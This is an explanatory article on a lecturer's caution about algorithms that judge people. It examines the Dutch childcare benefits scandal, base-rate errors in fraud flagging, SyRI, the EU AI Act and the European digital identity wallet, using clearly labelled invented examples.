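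## Why he is wary of algorithms that judge people

One of Nasrullah's set lectures starts with an exercise in which the audience has to act as an algorithm. According to Speakers Academy, he then explains the principles of algorithmic decision-making, which uses software rules or statistical models to make or steer decisions about people. He also tells the audience when they can use this technology and when they certainly can't, but the agency doesn't say which uses he rules out.

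In an invented example of such an exercise, a volunteer gets a stack of benefit applications and a card with rules that give one point each for a low income, a recent move and a late form. Anyone with two points goes to an inspector. One applicant has just left a violent husband, so she has moved and earns little. Her letter explains this, but the card has no rule for letters, so the volunteer has to send her to the inspector.

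In November 2023 the Dutch journalism platform De Correspondent wrote in a headline that a person is less predictable than a dredge pump. The comparison is useful, though it isn't clear who first made it, so it can't be attributed to Nasrullah. An engineer can measure a pump's vibrations and soon finds out whether a forecast of failure was right. People are harder to predict because, unlike pumps, they get divorced or misread forms. Replacing a pump a week too early also costs little, whereas a false accusation of fraud can do a family great harm.

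Searches found no columns by Nasrullah on government algorithms, the benefits scandal, the EU AI Act or digital identity. The benefits scandal is still the obvious Dutch case for testing the question he raises in his lecture.

### The benefits scandal

In the benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, the Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued thousands of parents over childcare benefits. The authority used a risk classification model. Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), an FAQ on its report about the scandal, describes the model as a self-learning algorithm for detecting incorrect applications and fraud. The model gave each application a risk score, and officials checked those with high scores.

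Nationality was one of the model's indicators, so two parents with otherwise identical forms could get different scores. In 2020 *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed that the tax authority had also kept secret blacklists for two decades, with both credible and unsubstantiated signals of possible fraud. People on them couldn't find out why they were listed or defend themselves. Being listed raised their risk score for childcare benefits, and an official looking at the score couldn't tell if an unsubstantiated signal had contributed to it.

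Low income entered the model less directly. *Kritische theorie en de toeslagenaffaire*, an article published by the Dutch Open University, explains that if the model predicted more errors among people with low incomes, officials mainly checked and corrected those people's applications. The tax authority then trained the model on these corrections, which made it focus even more on low incomes, while other citizens consistently escaped attention. The article compares this to a *fuik*, a fish trap that narrows as the fish swims in.

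In an invented example of this trap, low-income and higher-income parents are equally numerous, and 10% of the applications in each group contain an error. In the first year, officials check 600 low-income parents and 400 higher-income parents, and find 60 and 40 errors. A model that learns from those totals will rate low-income parents as riskier. If it then selects 800 low-income parents and 200 higher-income parents, officials will find 80 and 20 errors. Low-income parents will now seem to make four times as many mistakes, although neither group has changed. Dividing the errors by the number of checks would have exposed the problem, because the error rate is 10% for both groups in both rounds.

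A high score led to a check that could ruin a family. In Eychenne's *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, a nurse who answers calls on a helpline run by and for victims describes evicted families staying with relatives or friends, mothers with two jobs, and parents with depression. The helpline opened in March 2022, years after many of the tax office's letters had arrived.

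The law and the people who applied it contributed more than the model to the damage a check did. Bolhuis writes in *Mens of computer* (2021) ("Human or computer") that administrative judges supported the tax authority's all-or-nothing approach for years, even though a small mistake meant paying everything back. The country's highest general administrative court did not decide until the end of 2019 that the authority could take individual circumstances into account.

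If a mother received €9,000 in childcare benefit and couldn't account for €300 of it, she would repay €300 under a proportionate rule. Under all-or-nothing recovery, she would repay the full €9,000. The recovery rule determines that amount, even if a model selected her file.

The discrimination came partly from the model, and the financial ruin mostly from the harsh legal rule. If the tax authority had chosen people at random but kept the rule, it would still have ruined families, though the damage would have been spread more evenly over rich and poor, Dutch and foreign. With the model but not the rule, people with low incomes or foreign passports would still have received more than their share of unpleasant letters, but most would have kept their homes. In a briefing on algorithm policy, Amnesty International (2023) likewise says that the discriminatory algorithm helped cause the scandal,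 without calling it the only cause.

Nasrullah's view that the danger lies with the people behind AI fits this case well. Officials chose the indicators, and judges approved the recoveries. But the software also mattered, because a prejudiced inspector can review only a limited number of files a day, while a model applies the same prejudice to every application in the country. The model's score also looks neutral to whoever opens the file next.

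### Why most of the people a model flags can be innocent

Even when a model has no bias against any group, most of the people it flags can be honest. In an invented example, 100,000 people apply for a benefit and 2% of them cheat. A model that catches 90% of the cheats and wrongly flags 10% of the honest applicants would flag 1,800 cheats and 9,800 honest people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
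|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheats | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Honest applicants | 9,800 | 88,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 11,600 | 88,400 | 100,000 |

Of the 11,600 people flagged, only 1,800 cheated. The chance that a flagged person is a cheat is

$$P(\text{cheat}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.9\times0.02}{0.9\times0.02+0.1\times0.98}\approx 0.16$$

Honest applicants outnumber cheats by 49 to 1, so a model with even a small error rate among them wrongly flags many people. If a better model wrongly flagged only 5% of honest people, about 27% of those flagged would be cheats. For that share to reach half, the model would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest person in fifty.

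A real comparison is SyRI, a Dutch system that linked government data to find possible fraud. The government used it in a few neighbourhoods from the end of 2014, including parts of Capelle aan den IJssel with high unemployment. Amnesty International's *Je moet soms flink tegen de wet aan duwen* ("Sometimes you have to push hard against the law") cites ministry figures showing that investigators in Capelle found no fraud by 62 of the 113 people the system had flagged. The article concludes that the algorithm was wrong in more than half of the cases.

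That is a bad record if officials treat a flag as proof, but it may be a good one if they only use flags to choose whom to visit. If investigators found fraud in the other 51 cases, their success rate was 45%, and judging that rate would require knowing how much fraud they would have found by visiting 113 random homes in the same streets. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, a question that a system's accuracy doesn't settle.

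The invented benefit model is useful in the same limited way. If officials checked 11,600 applicants at random, they would find about 232 cheats, compared with 1,800 using the model. An agency could reasonably use it to decide which files to open first. But the agency shouldn't stop anyone's money because of a flag, since five out of six flags would be wrong. Nasrullah's rule about reliability clearly separates these uses, because stopping a payment requires much more accuracy than opening a file.

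### Are people any better?

A tax office can't examine every application closely, so it has to choose which ones to check, and officials have prejudices of their own. An audit found that the tax authority had paid attention to people with "a non-Western appearance" and focused on Turkish and Moroccan nationality. According to a column in Computable, a Dutch trade magazine for IT, customs officers also have an algorithm in their heads, one that apparently treats skin colour as suspicious behaviour. Anyone who checks one group more strictly will find more offences in it, while a smuggler from another group walks past unchecked.

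The columnist advised the finance minister to stop using algorithms, but that would return the choice to officials with the same prejudice. An auditor can at least test a model by changing only the nationality on 10,000 forms and seeing how many scores differ, which no one could do with a customs officer.

The test only works if the agency lets someone run it, and even with nationality removed, a postcode or a type of school can still indicate a person's origin. This is one reason to take seriously the claim in Amnesty International's briefing that it is practically impossible to develop algorithmic systems free of bias or discrimination. The same is true of human officials, so the claim is a better argument for constant checking than for a ban. A ban needs a further argument, such as that a model spreads its mistakes too widely or that citizens can't challenge it.

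Random checks are a simple remedy for the fish trap. If officials pick, say, one file in ten without looking at the score, they learn how often each group really makes mistakes, including the people the model ignores. They find fewer errors per file that way, but they can tell whether the model works. *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland* (summer 2024), from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), has a chapter on random sampling and the risks of systems that profile and select people.

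Official checks have shown that the problem went beyond one tax department. For *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022) ("Algorithms put to the test"), the Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms, and only three met its standards. Nine is too few to estimate a failure rate for the whole government, and the result is now four years old, but it shows that agencies were still using algorithms that fell short after the scandal had become public. In another case, the student finance agency DUO gave priority to students with a migrant background in its fraud checks, according to *Computer Says Criminal* by the Amsterdam debating centre De Balie.

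A more recent official assessment, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (February 2026), concentrates on recruitment rather than benefits. It finds that employers and job seekers are both using AI much more, for everything from writing job ads to video interviews with virtual recruiters. Employers have even less chance than the tax office to learn from their mistakes, because a company never sees how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, while a benefits inspector who checks an honest parent eventually finds out that she was honest.

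### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans some uses and classes others as high-risk. *De AI act*, a factsheet from the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, lists recruitment, policing and access to public services such as welfare and healthcare among the high-risk uses. The list includes an exception for fraud detection under creditworthiness, but not under public services.

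The developer of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Before using such a system, a public body has to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. Someone affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

Those duties might have brought the benefits model to light sooner, because an assessment would have required the tax authority to justify including nationality, which is hard to do. But European privacy law and the ban on discrimination already applied when the tax authority was using the model, so the lack of enforcement was a bigger problem than the lack of rules. The AI Act also wouldn't have changed all-or-nothing recovery, which was a matter of Dutch law and would have been just as harsh if officials had done everything on paper.

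An explanation also has to come in time to be useful. Bolhuis relays a warning from the news programme Nieuwsuur that citizens have almost no chance against the government if they object after the six-week legal limit. A parent who learns in week eight that a faulty score led to her letter is therefore unlikely to succeed, even with an excellent argument.

The law also has to define AI. Lawmakers changed the original 2021 proposal partly in response to criticism of its definition, according to *De Europese AI-verordening* (Meuwese and Wolswinkel, 2024). The final version excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. The three-rule card in the invented exercise would therefore probably fall outside the Act, even though it can treat an applicant just as unfairly as a self-learning model.

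The bans have applied since February 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to follow on 2 August 2026, though the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 for systems already in use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would postpone the duties until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as those that judge benefit claims. A benefits office therefore can no longer safely rely on the original timetable to know what it must do in December 2026.

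Van Daalen writes in *Europa moet uit het AI-slop* (2026), an opinion piece in a Dutch law journal, that Europe once took pride in its regulation and now mostly sees it as a brake. He thinks the proposed Omnibus mainly shows that Brussels struggles to develop a forward-looking vision of AI and data. A postponement would make people on benefits wait longer for safeguards that the scandal had already shown they needed.

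### European digital identity

Nasrullah has also lectured on pitfalls in policy on European decentralised identity, but his agency doesn't say what they are. The policy requires every EU member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026, according to *Europese Digitale Identiteit* (2025), a report by the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM. People will be able to use it to identify themselves online, share information and sign documents.

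"Decentralised" means that people keep their credentials themselves instead of having every website look them up in one central database. For example, a government might issue a digitally signed statement that someone is over 18, which she keeps on her phone. She can show it to a shop, which can check the signature without learning her name or date of birth.

The plans go much further than DigiD, the login Dutch people use for government services, according to a Universiteit Leiden (2022) article on an essay in *Trouw* by the law professor Bart Custers. Custers saw many loose ends in the plans. Leertouwer (2026) writes that citizens could carry their licence, health card and other credentials in one app, the EU's digital identity wallet, if they trust it enough to use it.

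The wallet could help or hurt the people whom algorithms judge. A parent who can send a verified income statement with one tap is less likely to make the small mistakes that once ruined families. But when proof is that easy to give, organisations have a reason to ask for more. A landlord who would never have asked for three years of tax returns on paper may ask for them in an app, and could then use them to calculate his own risk score.
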